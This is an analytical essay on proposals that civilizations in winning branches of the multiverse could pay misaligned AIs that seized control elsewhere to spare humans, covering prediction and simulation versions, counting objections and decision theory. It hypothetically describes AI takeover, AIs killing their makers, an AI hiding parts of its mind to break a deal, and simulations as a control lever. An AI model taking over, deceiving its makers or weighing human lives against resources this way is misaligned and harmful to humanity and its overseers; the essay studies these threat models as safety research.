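# Predicting the values of possible misaligned AIs in order to pay them

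## The proposed payment and what the payers would have to know

In this report, a misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and has taken control of their world. People who lose control to such an AI have almost nothing to bargain with, because it can already take whatever they might offer. A handful of writers on AI safety have proposed that someone else could do the bargaining. If reality contains many versions of history, in some of them people built AI that did what they wanted, kept control of their future and gained enormous resources. Such an aligned civilization could spend a little of its wealth on whatever the misaligned AIs in other histories want, provided that those AIs leave their own makers alive.

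The payers never meet the AIs they hope to influence and cannot ask them what they want. An AI that wants one thing has no use for payment in another, so the proposal depends on accurately predicting what the AIs value.

### Branches, measure and trade without contact

The "many versions of history" usually come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of history, and the branches no longer interact. Each branch has a weight, called its measure. If a quantum device shows red with probability one quarter, the branches in which it shows red have a quarter of the total measure. Someone who cares about all the branches weighs what happens in each by its measure, just as they would weigh possible outcomes by probability if there were only one world. A winning branch is one where the civilization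 kept control, and a losing branch is one where a misaligned AI took over.

Nothing can travel from a winning branch to a losing one, so any bargain between them has to be an acausal trade, in which each party acts on a prediction of what the other does. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets out two boxes, one holding a thousand dollars and the other either a million or nothing. It puts in the million only if it has predicted that the player will leave the thousand behind. The boxes are already filled when the player chooses, yet players who leave the thousand tend to get the million. The predictor need not be very accurate. Nate Soares (2022) points out in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that a player who values money linearly should leave the thousand if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

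Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, adds the condition that the prediction must depend on what the player would really do. A clever agent defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate regardless. Misaligned AIs would have the same incentive to defect against payers who rewarded them whatever they did.

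### One planet for ten

David Matolcsi makes the most concrete version of the offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. An AI that has taken over gives up one planet, Earth, and lets the people on it live freely for at least a billion years. In return, in the branches where humans won, they give the AI ten planets to use for its own purposes. Matolcsi would reduce this payment in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking power. He would still pay two planets for the permanent survival of some free human population, and would add another ten for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not object to.

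Consider first why an AI might agree. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It has linear value: each further planet's worth of paperclips is worth as much to it as the last, however many it already has. Suppose it also cares about paperclips in every branch, weighted by measure. Sparing Earth costs it one planet in the losing branches and brings it ten in the winning ones, so if the two groups have equal measure it comes out nine planets ahead. With W for the measure of the winning branches and L for that of the losing branches, the trade pays whenever 10W is greater than L, that is, whenever winning branches make up more than one eleventh of the total. (This takes the AI to be the only one on the payroll.)

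Prediction errors weaken the AI's incentive to spare Earth. Suppose the payers have probability a of judging correctly whether the AI spared Earth, and that winning and losing branches have equal measure. An AI that spares Earth can expect 10a planets. One that does not can expect 10(1 − a) planets from payers who misjudge it, plus the Earth it kept. Sparing Earth is better for the AI if a is above 55%, so at these rates the payers would need only a rough prediction of its conduct.

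An AI with more limited wants should accept a smaller payment. If it cares only about its own survival, or about finishing some large but bounded task, one more planet hardly helps it, while a promise of survival in the winning branches might help a great deal. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask such an AI for much more than Earth, and perhaps even ask it to hand its world over to an AI aligned with its makers. The linear AI is harder to satisfy, and most of the argument is about whether anyone can offer it enough.

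Giving ten planets for one can make sense to humans because few people value planets the way the paperclip maximizer does. Most see a vast difference between an Earth whose people live and an Earth whose people die, but almost none between owning a billion planets and owning ten fewer. A commenter under Soares's post gave an extreme version of this view, saying they would take a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including their loved ones, over a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of anything at all. Matolcsi says that the part of him that wants the deal is the part that thinks "I don't want my friends and their children to be killed".

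Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness, because the payers could have filled those ten planets with happy people. Soares leans the same way and guesses that one big universe holds more than twice the value of two small ones. Matolcsi answers that the payers need not agree among themselves, because a small faction could make the payment out of its own share.

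A harder worry is that even that faction might not pay once it was safe. Matolcsi himself fears that a million years after a happy outcome, he would look at ten good planets and find that he had become a total utilitarian. Some commenters replied that nothing a person says today can bind that later self. Matolcsi compares his pledge to a child's promise to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which he thinks a rich adult would usually honor. That seems plausible for such a small sum, but the comparison works less well for someone who by then sees a use for every planet.

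### What the AI would really be giving up

Matolcsi calls ten a made-up number, and the AI may also give up more than a single planet by sparing people. Its quickest way to expand into space could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Sparing people would then delay the AI's expansion, and it would lose galaxies because the expansion of the universe carries some of them out of reach every year. Matolcsi takes from the philosopher Toby Ord an estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. He puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million after allowing for alien civilizations that might take territory in the meantime.

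Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated a similar or smaller loss to an AI from sparing humanity in a comment on another of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would slow it by more like a month than a year. Others estimated a larger loss. One commenter under Matolcsi's post argued that an AI that left humans alone for a year would give them a year to build a rival, and that it could lose a noticeable fraction of the future as a result.

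These figures all rest on rough reasoning about a situation nobody has seen. If the low ones are right, a civilization that owns its share of the universe would give up only a trivial part of it in exchange for a single Earth. Matolcsi calculates that if everyone now alive received an equal share, eighty people pooling theirs would have a hundred-millionth of the whole, roughly the fraction lost to a year's delay at his upper figure. He would want to pay somewhat more than that, to leave the AI a margin and to allow for the chance that winning branches are in the minority.

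### Prediction or simulation

In one of the bargain's two forms, which relies on prediction, the payers work out which AIs took over in other branches and which of those spared their makers. They then spend resources on the goals of the AIs that did. The AI, in turn, works out that civilizations like its makers' would do this. This form doesn't require a copy of the AI to exist on the payers' side, so the payers have to know what the AI wanted, such as paperclips, and make it themselves.

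In the simulation version, the payers run many simulated worlds, each containing a society about to build advanced AI. The simulations are convincing enough that an AI that has only just taken over cannot tell it is in one. To earn its reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the humans otherwise unharmed, and change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm humans. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it complies, the payers reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on.

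An AI that has really taken over sees the same evidence as the simulated ones. If winning civilizations run enough simulations, most young AIs in its position are simulated, and it should conclude that it probably is too. For a paperclip maximizer, sparing Earth then means losing one planet in the less likely case that it is real and gaining ten in the more likely case that it is simulated. Matolcsi admits that counting real and simulated AIs this way may not be valid in an infinite universe, where people use measure instead. In that case, he suggests using physical planets with a fake sky instead of simulations, and he sees no reason to give those planets less weight than Earth.

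Soares argued in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the simulations add nothing, and that any force the argument has comes from surviving branches paying the AI. Matolcsi largely accepts this for an AI that reasons well about acausal trade, since a million simulations paying ten planets each should influence it no more than a single prediction backed by ten million planets. He keeps the simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason that way. Like many people, it may respond to a high chance of being in a simulation but ignore a purely logical bargain.

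### History of the proposal

Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it in 2007 on the SL4 mailing list, an early forum for discussing superhuman AI, and then developed it in a series of blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Nelson wanted to persuade a rogue AI that it might be living in a simulation run by a powerful friend of humanity, who would reward it for kindness and punish it for cruelty. He also drafted an "Open Promise", under which people would commit in advance to whatever bargain a later, friendly AI judged best, as long as it took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom spent a page or two of his book *Superintelligence* on a version of the idea, under the name "anthropic capture". The EA Forum defines this as a method of control in which an AI suspects it is in a simulation and tries to behave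 in ways the simulators would reward. That December, Bostrom (2014) looked at second-best ways of giving an AI acceptable values in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, and the Future of Humanity Institute, his research center at Oxford, suggested that creative use of acausal trade might help where nobody had a reliable means of control.

In October 2022, Soares wrote a post arguing against hopes of this kind. He said that a paperclip maximizer won't do its makers favors just because it shares a decision theory with them; someone has to pay it in paperclips. When a reader asked about neighboring branches where humanity had succeeded, Soares said a trade might be possible but thought it unlikely. Matolcsi wrote his post two years later to defend the version he felt Soares had neglected. He dropped Nelson's punishments, partly on moral grounds and partly because a clever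 AI may refuse on principle to give in to threats. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from September 2025, lists acausal compensation among the reasons a misaligned AI might keep humans alive.

### The two things the payers do not know

The payers know their own history, including the AIs they built and perhaps some they nearly built, but they have no record of an AI that took over in another branch. The problem of working out what such an AI wants, called the identification problem, is hardest in the prediction version, where the payers must choose a goal before they can spend anything on it. Payers who use simulations can examine the AI they simulate, but they still have to decide which AIs to simulate, and an AI unlike any they thought of has little reason to expect a reward.

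The other difficulty is that the budget is limited. Soares objected that the survivors would owe something to AIs that make giant gold obelisks as well as AIs that make paperclips, and to a great many others. If the payers set aside ten planets and count a thousand possible goals, an even split gives each goal a hundredth of a planet, while each AI is supposed to give up a whole one. Matolcsi thinks the number of goals doesn't matter as long as the payers can draw AIs at random in roughly the proportions in which they arise.

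Both questions matter only if an AI would keep the bargain once it expected payment. Everything below assumes that it would, which is a large assumption. An AI might dismiss talk of simulators out of hand, as most people do, or have a built-in axiom that its world is real, a possibility Nelson listed in 2007. It might fail to make its successors keep the bargain. It might also kill a great many people while still fighting for control, because a few planets elsewhere would matter little to it compared with the risk of losing. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but worth pursuing given the stakes, and Matolcsi says his proposal is no sure defense.

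## The case that the payers could not find or afford the right AI

In the comments under *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares doubted the trade partly because the branches where humanity loses would not all contain the same AI. He thought it more likely that humanity survives in 1% of branches, paperclips fill another 1%, giant gold obelisks fill another 1%, and so on down a long list, than that humanity survives in 1% and paperclips fill the other 99%.

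The survivors would need to pay each kind of AI separately. The cost would be trivial on Soares's illustrative percentages, since ten planets for each of 99 goals comes to 990 planets. But the survivors don't have a list of these goals. Soares expected them to struggle to work out what had killed everyone else, and thought even paying for a mixture of likely goals looked dicey.

### What the survivors could find out

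Soares doubts that the payers could learn much about what an AI wants by looking at what its makers trained it to do. He expects an AI to pursue "a bunch of correlates of the training signal", meaning things that tended to go along with reward during training, and his post uses "paperclips" to stand for whatever odd goal training happens to produce. Two groups of people with the same intentions could then end up with AIs that want quite different things. The survivors' own AI would also be a poor guide to what a misaligned AI wants, because it turned out as its makers hoped.

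The survivors could invent plausible AIs, but those AIs may never have arisen in any branch. In the 2024 thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares compared the task of finding the right AI to reconstructing a gas in a chamber, where a believable arrangement of the particles is much easier to produce than the correct one.

A rough idea of the AI's goal might not be enough either. Soares illustrates this with the reverse case, in which a human has persuaded a paperclip maximizer to fill half the universe with diamonds. The human explains that a diamond is four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI answers that this leaves far too much open, and that if it has to guess, it may build something with almost no value to the human. Payers making paperclips for an AI they have never met would have to guess too. If the AI cares about one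 exact molecular shape, planets full of a slightly different shape are worth nothing to it.

Payers who use simulations can avoid this last problem if they simulated the right AI, because they can give it its planets and let it build what it likes.

The payers also need to know whether the AI kept its side of the bargain. Much of Soares's 2022 post is about a related case, in which humans decide whether to let an AI out of a box in return for half the universe. Their decision has to depend on what that particular AI will later do, and he thinks they could not tell. An AI that plans to break the deal can make every argument that an honest one can, and it can hide parts of its mind in places its makers don't understand. This seems a smaller worry for a civilization that owns galaxies and has superintelligent help, because it could probably read the mind of any AI it could examine. But it can't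 examine the AI in the other branch, and being able to read minds would be little help in working out which AI that is.

### Other uses for the money

Soares makes another "too many goals" argument, this time about the payers. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he argues that too few distant simulators care about humanity in particular to pay an AI in paperclips, because their goodwill has to stretch over countless other things. He asks why they would save humans and not, say, put up gold obelisks. Even if some of them would pay for a spared star system, he is not sure that their offer would beat the other offers.

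He also thinks that payers who want as many happy people as possible should spend their resources in their own universe. Paperclips take the fewest resources to make where a paperclip maximizer is already at work, and flourishing civilizations take the fewest to support where there is already an aligned AI. One commenter thought the extra cost of trading across universes was plausibly quite small. Even if that cost is large, the argument does not apply to payers like Matolcsi, who would accept a poor rate of exchange.

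If anyone does pay, Soares thinks the more likely buyers are aliens who meet the AI at the edge of its territory. The AI might have scanned its makers' brains before killing them, in case somebody wanted the scans. These aliens would have a great advantage over payers in another branch, because they could deal with the AI directly and pay entirely in paperclips instead of spreading their resources over many possible goals. This would be much worse for the people concerned than the outcome Matolcsi wants, because they would die, and copies of them might later live in the care of aliens.

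The payers might also face rival bidders. In the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares imagined an AI in another losing branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turned one into staples. This could be the better offer if the rival's branch has more measure than the branch where humans survive. Matolcsi, answering similar worries elsewhere in the thread, pointed out that an AI with linear value would not give up several planets to get one. Some humans would do so for the sake of Earth, and he expected few AIs to be as attached to anything in our universe. I find that convincing about how much the payers would need to offer, but it only helps if they already know what to offer.

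Cost is a serious objection only if the number of possible goals is enormous. Suppose a civilization owned all the matter in the observable universe, set aside a millionth of it for rescues and divided that evenly among a million goals. Each goal would get a trillionth of the total, which is still about 3 × 10^16 Earth masses.

### A bill for 2^100 AIs

The commenter quetzal_rainbow argued in the same thread that the number really is that large. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe any misaligned superintelligence that could come from Earth. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 100 bits can distinguish 2^100 different AIs. The assumption is not extravagant, since a dozen typed characters take up 96 bits.

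To be sure of including whichever AI took over in another branch, the payers would have to simulate all 2^100 possible AIs and be ready to give each one ten planets. The commenter put this at about 10^33 simulations and 10^34 planets. Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so that many Earth-sized planets would contain about 10^84 atoms, more than the roughly 10^80 protons in the observable universe.

The calculation needs two corrections. First, 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30, not 10^33, so the total payment would be about 1.3 × 10^31 planets. Second, dividing the number of protons in the universe by the number of atoms in the Earth overstates how many Earths the universe's matter could make, because an average atom in the Earth weighs as much as about 27 protons. By mass, 10^80 protons would make about 3 × 10^28 Earths. The corrected payment is still roughly 450 times all the matter available, even before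 counting the resources needed to run the simulations, which Matolcsi expects to be small next to the payments.

The commenter then asked what would happen if the payers spent everything they had anyway. At ten planets each, they could reward about 3 × 10^27 AIs, or one in 450 of the possible kinds. An AI that had just taken over would therefore estimate about a 0.2% chance that it was in one of their simulations. Its expected reward for sparing Earth would be 0.2% of ten planets, or about a fiftieth of a planet (the commenter's own figure was a thousandth). An AI that simply wants more planets would take Earth, because sparing it would mean giving up a whole planet if its world were real.

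Lowering the offer to one planet each would still leave the bill about 45 times too large, and the AI would have nothing to gain.

The number of bits needed to describe the possible AIs matters most, because each extra bit doubles the total payment. A civilization that spent all the matter in the observable universe could pay ten planets to each of about 2^91 AIs. Nobody proposes spending that much, and a civilization can reach only part of the observable universe. With a hundred-millionth of the matter, roughly the share that Matolcsi thought a small group of people might put up, the limit is about 65 bits. If 60 bits were enough, the total payment would be less than a billionth of the matter in the observable universe.

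The argument depends heavily on a figure of 100 bits, for which quetzal_rainbow gave no reason. A real AI contains far more than 100 bits of detail, but the payers need only the details that affect what it wants, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The count also treats every possible AI as equally likely, though some goals are probably much more common than others.

The counting argument's most important assumption is that one civilization has to pay every possible AI out of its own resources. Matolcsi's reply depends entirely on rejecting this assumption.

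### Trading with partners who may not exist

Doubt about the other party can also shrink a bargain that both sides have the resources for. A series of forum posts on acausal trade models this with separate rooms, each of which holds an agent with some probability. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world according to how much the agent likes it. An agent can act only in its own room, but it can give up some of what it wants there to produce something that an agent in another room wants. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others value. For misaligned AIs, the rooms represent branches.

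The main obstacles to trade in this model are practical. If every agent is unusual in its own way, it is almost impossible for any of them to work out which others exist. Their goals may be hard to satisfy together, they may disagree about what counts as a fair deal, and some of their makers may have built them to refuse acausal trade. There could still be enough possible agents for a good deal of trade to happen, but the number probably has to be very large because the trade depends on so much guesswork.

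An example with two agents shows the effect of uncertainty. Each can help the other, but gives up more of its own utility for each further bit of help. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, it gives up x per unit to raise it further. If both agents certainly exist, each does best by raising the other's utility by 1. Each gives up 1/2 (the integral of x from 0 to 1) and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

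Now suppose that each agent thinks the other exists only with probability q. A unit of promised help is worth only q to it, so it stops giving when the next unit would cost more than q. It therefore gives q instead of 1, at a cost of q²/2. With probability q the other agent exists and gives q back, so the expected return is q², and the expected gain is

q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

With q at one half, the gain falls from 1/2 to 1/8, a quarter of what it was. With q at one tenth, it falls to 1/200, a hundredth of what it was. This is called the "double decrease" because the other agent is less likely to be there and also gives less if it is.

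The example makes the strong assumptions that the two agents are in exactly the same position and know it, and that each reasons that the other will decide as it does. It also assumes that their utilities are on a common scale and that a fair deal benefits both equally. It leaves out agents that trade because they might have been somebody else, a motive that some of Matolcsi's commenters rely on when they describe the bargain as insurance.

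Having fewer partners also doesn't automatically lead to the double decrease. If an agent has n partners who certainly exist, and helping one doesn't change the resources needed to help another, it gains n/2 in total. Losing a partner then reduces its gain by 1/2 and doesn't affect its other trades. A smaller network makes everyone give less to the remaining partners only if agents can help several partners at once with fewer resources than they would need to help each one separately.

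The probability q could also be the chance that the payers have guessed an AI's goal correctly, but it would affect Matolcsi's bargain differently, because the AI cannot spare a little less of Earth as its doubts grow. Suppose that the AI values resources linearly and that the branches where it wins have the same measure as those where the payers win. If the payers offer ten planets in exchange for Earth, the AI should spare Earth if q is above one tenth and take it if q is below, unless they raise their offer.

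Human payers could raise their offer a long way. If there were one chance in a million that they had the right goal, they would need to offer somewhat more than a million planets, which is still a tiny share of what they own. If the chance were one in 2^100, they would need to offer more planets than could be made from all the matter in the observable universe.

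## The case that the number of possible AIs does not matter

In quetzal_rainbow's calculation, one civilization has to pay every AI that might have taken over somewhere. Matolcsi answered, in the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that each civilization can instead "spin a big quantum wheel" and pay only the AI that comes up. The wheel could be any device whose result depends on a quantum event. On the many-worlds view, every result comes up in some branches, so one surviving civilization makes paperclips and another makes gold obelisks. Every AI therefore gets paid somewhere, even though each civilization pays only one.

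Having more possible kinds of AI makes the reward for sparing Earth rarer, but it makes the opportunities to spare Earth rarer by the same factor. If there are 2^100 equally common kinds, an AI of one kind gets its ten planets in only one winning branch out of every 2^100. It also takes over, and so can spare Earth, in only one losing branch out of every 2^100.

Matolcsi had already made the point more generally in a footnote to his post. If the payers can sample fairly accurately from the goals of the misaligned AIs that humans might build, each goal turns up about as often among the things humans pay for as among the AIs that really took over. He wrote that acausal reasoning is hard and that he was a little worried he had got it wrong, in which case he would fall back on the simulation version.

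### Why the number of goals cancels out

Let W be the measure of the winning branches and L the measure of the losing ones. AIs of kind i make up a share p_i of the misaligned AIs that arise, and the payers' lottery picks kind i with probability q_i. An AI that spares its makers gives up a share c of its universe. Payers who draw that AI's kind spend a share b of their own universe on its goal. For simplicity, all the universes are the same size.

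Take an AI of kind i that has linear value and cares about every branch according to its measure. If AIs of its kind spare their makers, they give up c in each branch where they took over, and those branches have measure L·p_i. They receive b in each winning branch where the payers drew their kind, and those have measure W·q_i. The AI gains if

W·b·q_i > L·p_i·c.

If the lottery matches reality, q_i equals p_i, and both sides can be divided by it. That leaves

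W·b > L·c.

This condition does not depend on the kind of AI or the number of kinds, so it is the same for a goal that half of all misaligned AIs share as for a goal that only one in a trillion has.

Suppose c is one part in a hundred million, Matolcsi's upper figure for what the AI loses from a year's delay, and b is one part in ten million, which he thinks people would offer "quite easily". Suppose also that winning and losing branches have equal measure, with each counted in units of one universe.

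| | 1,000 equally common goals | 2^100 equally common goals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AIs with each goal | 10^-3 | 7.9 × 10^-31 |
| What AIs with that goal give up | 10^-11 | 7.9 × 10^-39 |
| What they receive | 10^-10 | 7.9 × 10^-38 |
| Received for each unit given up | 10 | 10 |

The quantities in the second column are extremely small, but in both cases the AI gets back ten units for each one it gives up.

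The same arithmetic applies if the payers split their budget instead of drawing lots. Ten planets split among a thousand goals gives each goal a hundredth of a planet, and an AI with one of those goals gives up a planet in only one losing branch in a thousand. Averaged over all the losing branches, it loses a thousandth of a planet and gets back a hundredth.

An AI that values resources linearly is indifferent between the lottery and the split, since getting b in a share q_i of the winning branches is worth as much to it as getting b·q_i in all of them. The lottery is much easier for the payers. Suppose they set aside a ten-millionth of the matter in the observable universe and split it evenly among 2^100 goals. Each goal would get about 14 trillion tons, the mass of an asteroid roughly 20 kilometers across. That is a substantial payment, but to make it they would have to work out what 2^100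 different AIs wanted and then build it all, while a lottery would require them to do this for only one AI.

The other quantities do not cancel. At these figures, winning branches again have to make up more than one eleventh of the total. If they make up 1%, the payers must spend about a millionth of their universe. If the ratio of W to L is below one in a hundred million, they could not pay enough even by spending everything. The payment must also rise with the AI's sacrifice. An AI that expected to lose a thousandth of its universe by sparing people would want more than a thousandth of the payers' universe in return.

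Different AIs will also lose different amounts, because some will mind delay more than others. Matolcsi proposes that the payers look at how much the AI they drew expected to lose and give it significantly more. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that the trade should work if the total resources that payers across the multiverse devote to rescues, weighted by measure, exceed the total that AIs have to give up to keep their makers alive. He thought this would probably take few resources, and that a total payment of around one part in ten million would give decent results. He expected the payment to be much larger if the payers also wanted to change how the AI takes over, or if competition between AIs meant that any delay would lose them a great deal.

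### What the AI has to care about

An AI that has just taken over might well object to treating its own victory as a 1-in-2^100 event, because it knows that it exists and has won, and any particular civilization is almost certain not to pay it.

The reply depends on what the AI values. A paperclip maximizer that cares about paperclips in every branch has no reason to give its own branch extra weight. It could turn Earth into paperclips only in the branches where it took over, which have a measure of L·p_i. If it counted its own branch at full weight and the other branches at their tiny measure, it would refuse every offer, and the number of possible goals would matter a great deal. An AI that cares only about its own branch would also refuse, however few possible goals there were, because nobody in another branch can make paperclips in its branch.

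The argument depends less on linear value than it might seem to. An AI that wanted one monument in each branch would prefer an even split to a lottery that gives it ten planets in very few branches, because the even split could give it a monument in every winning branch. But a rare payment should still be enough, since this AI has the rest of its universe to build in and would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth. An AI that rounds very small measures down to zero is a bigger problem, because it would ignore a payment that comes in one branch out of 2^100, even though its own branches are just as rare.

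### Wrong guesses that are right elsewhere

Alexey Turchin (avturchin on LessWrong) reached the same conclusion by considering the payers' mistakes. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he imagined trying to resurrect a particular person by filling a computer file with quantum random numbers. The chance of getting the right person is negligible, but an enormous number of copies of the experimenter are doing the same thing in other branches, and together they produce about one correct copy of each person.

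Turchin applied this to both sides of the bargain. If the payers model the wrong AI, their model correctly describes some other AI that took over elsewhere. Likewise, if an AI has a wrong picture of its benefactors, the picture fits some other benefactors. He concluded that, to a first approximation, the payers could ignore the number of branches and consider only how likely a civilization is to build an aligned AI. He put that probability at 10%, give or take a factor of ten, and the payment at ten planets for each planet of living humans. This barely satisfies the inequality, which requires the payers to offer more than nine planets for one if 10% of branches win. If only 1% win, which is still within his range, they need to offer more than 99.

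An older LessWrong post, *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, works through the resurrection case in more detail. It starts from Paul Almond's 2006 thought experiment, in which a technician loses someone's brain scan and refills the file with random quantum bits, so that the right scan appears in some branch. But the person survives in only a tiny fraction of branches. In the post's simplified example, Bob wants to bring back a friend and knows only that his name was either John Smith or John Simpson. The friend was John Smith, but Bob tosses a quantum coin to decide whom to bring back and gets John Simpson. In another universe, where the dead friend was John Simpson, another Bob tosses the same coin. Half of the branches from each universe now contain a John Smith, so together they contain as much of him as there was before he died.

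This works only if both Bobs toss the coin and look after whoever appears, even though each has an even chance of creating a stranger. Survivors who pay misaligned AIs are in the same position. A civilization that draws a corkscrew maximizer helps people who lost to corkscrew maximizers, and relies on other civilizations to help people who lost to something else. According to the post, some Bobs probably won't take part, but others with more resources could create extra minds to make up for them. If only a fraction f of winning civilizations pay, W·b in the inequality becomes W·f·b. With the table's figures, the trade still works if more than a tenth of them pay.

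A commenter under the resurrection post objected that people are not random combinations of traits. People get their memories and skills from the lives they lead, so filling in the gaps at random will mostly produce people who could never have lived, with memories that contradict each other and skills they never practiced. They would not be correct copies of anyone, anywhere. The reply was to simulate a history instead, choosing only its unknown starting facts at random, and to take whoever comes out of it. The commenter still doubted that anybody could tell how much of the output would be fiction.

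I think the objection carries over to AIs. The errors Turchin describes cancel only if every wrong guess describes an AI that arises somewhere, in about the right proportion. A payment to an AI that never arises helps nobody, and if q differs from p, some AIs will receive too little to make the bargain worthwhile for them.

### How the payers would draw an AI

Matolcsi's answer is also to simulate a history. The payers would run the same kind of simulated society as in the simulation version of the bargain, with chance events left random. If a misaligned AI takes over in the simulation, it is their sample of the possible AIs, and they can examine its goal.

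The payers would not need a list of possible goals or estimates of how common each one is. If the simulations are faithful, each goal will come up in proportion to how common it is, including goals that nobody would have thought of. This is an advantage over the approach Soares had in mind, in which the survivors try to guess what killed everyone else. One commenter in the thread distinguished between sampling from a set of worlds and generating random programs until one turns out to be a possible trading partner. The second method would give the payers minds that no civilization would ever build. The commenter also suggested that the payers might be able to compute an approximate average over many AIs without sampling any.

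The payers could also let life evolve on the physical planets that Matolcsi keeps in reserve. This would be slow, but they would not need to write a convincing history. Other methods may do part of the job with less computation. *acausal normalcy*, an essay on agreements between parties who cannot communicate, argues that writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other takes much less computation than simulating each other. Proofs could help the payers establish that an AI would keep the bargain, but the payers would still need some way to choose which AI to write proofs about.

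Drawing one goal does not take more computation when there are more possible goals. A civilization needs to simulate enough histories to get one takeover, whether there are a thousand possible goals or 2^100.

But Matolcsi's own moral rules would make the sample less faithful. To avoid creating simulated people who suffer, he would prefer to fill the simulations with unconscious stand-ins or actors from outside. He also refuses to create any being that would never be glad to exist, so he could not include a permanently miserable AI in the sample. If such an AI arose for real, it might realize that nobody would ever simulate it, which makes its q in the inequality zero, and feel free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this, and thinks such an AI is unlikely.

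He thinks it more likely that an AI will want something the payers find abhorrent, in which case he would try to negotiate a substitute. If an AI loved hunting foxes, he might offer it thirty planets instead of ten, provided that it hunted only robot foxes that could not feel anything. He concedes that some AIs may accept no substitute that the payers could tolerate, and the lottery would then select a goal that nobody was willing to pay for.

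### If there is only one world

The quantum wheel works only if other branches exist, and not everyone believes they do. Matolcsi told quetzal_rainbow that people who reject the multiverse should stop thinking about acausal trade and go back to his simulations. He did not see how the diversity of AIs would be a problem for the simulations, as long as each AI thought it was probably in one.

Greenblatt thought the argument should work without simulations or a multiverse, provided that the AI follows something like updateless decision theory and starts from reasonable beliefs. An agent that follows this theory sticks to the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. The standard test is a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the player for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player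 $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would have paid on tails. A player who has seen tails can only lose by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless player pays.

For a misaligned AI in a single world, W and L become the probabilities, judged from some earlier point, that humans keep control and that they lose it. The inequality is unchanged, so the number of goals still cancels. But the AI already knows that humans lost and that nobody will make paperclips in return for Earth. For the trade to work, it must spare people anyway, for a payment it would have received if humans had kept control.

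This requires much more of the AI than the version with real branches, and the people in the thread did not agree that it would be rational. Anthony DiGiovanni said he cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, no longer fully endorses it, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. He found it puzzling that someone who cared only about one real world would let an earlier self, who knew less, overrule a later one. An AI that came to share DiGiovanni's view would take Earth unless it thought it might be in a simulation.

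### Paperclips and corkscrews

Matolcsi offered a case to show that a simulated AI need not resemble the real one. Suppose there is no multiverse and there are just two AIs. One took over the real world, and aliens in another galaxy are simulating the other. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews. Their code, histories and surroundings all differ, but neither can tell whether its world is real. God tells them both that they are the only two AIs and that one of them is in a simulation. The aliens will give the simulated AI ten real planets if it gives up one of its own, but the real AI will get nothing for giving up a planet.

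Each AI thinks it has an even chance of being the simulated one, so by giving up a planet it gains five planets and loses half a planet in expectation. Both AIs should therefore give one up. The AI in the real world spares its makers, even though the aliens never knew what it wanted and put no resources toward its goal.

If this is right, it also undercuts quetzal_rainbow's conclusion that an AI would see almost no chance of being in a simulation. The commenter put that chance at 0.01%, and the corrected arithmetic puts it at about 0.2%. Both figures are only the chance that the payers simulated an AI of the same kind as the one doing the reasoning. The AI should compare that with the chance that a real takeover produced an AI of its kind, which is one in 2^100 if all kinds are equally likely. Its confidence that it is simulated then depends on how many simulated takeovers there are for each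 real one. A hundred would make it 99% confident, and rewarding all hundred would take only a thousand planets.

Soares replied that the argument depended on God telling the AIs that they were the only two. A real AI has no such guarantee. It can see that its universe obeys simple physical laws and give some probability to being in an ordinary branch of it. The simulation hypothesis also requires that the simulators happened to pick an AI exactly like it. If they were choosing among 2^N possible AIs, the hypothesis becomes 2^N times less likely, and the payers would have to simulate an exponential number of AIs to compensate. This is the counting argument again, applied to the AI's beliefs instead of the payers' budget.

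Matolcsi answered that the AI faces the same uncertainty about the real world. It does not know which AIs the laws of physics tend to produce, so an AI exactly like itself is just as surprising in a real branch as in a simulation, and the factor of 2^N applies to both. He imagined an AI that knew only that half of all civilizations align their AI and that each of those runs two simulations of a takeover. It should assign a probability of two thirds to being simulated. If it then noticed that gravity is 9.8 m/s², that its makers have two eyes and that one of them is called Sam Altman, its estimate should stay at two thirds, because as far as it can tell, none of this is more likely in a real world than in a simulated one.

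The central disagreement was whether an AI that has just taken over could tell real histories from plausible invented ones better than the payers could. Matolcsi granted that the payers would have a problem if it could. But he saw no reason to expect this from a young AI, when the payers would have a galactic civilization and its superintelligences to help them.

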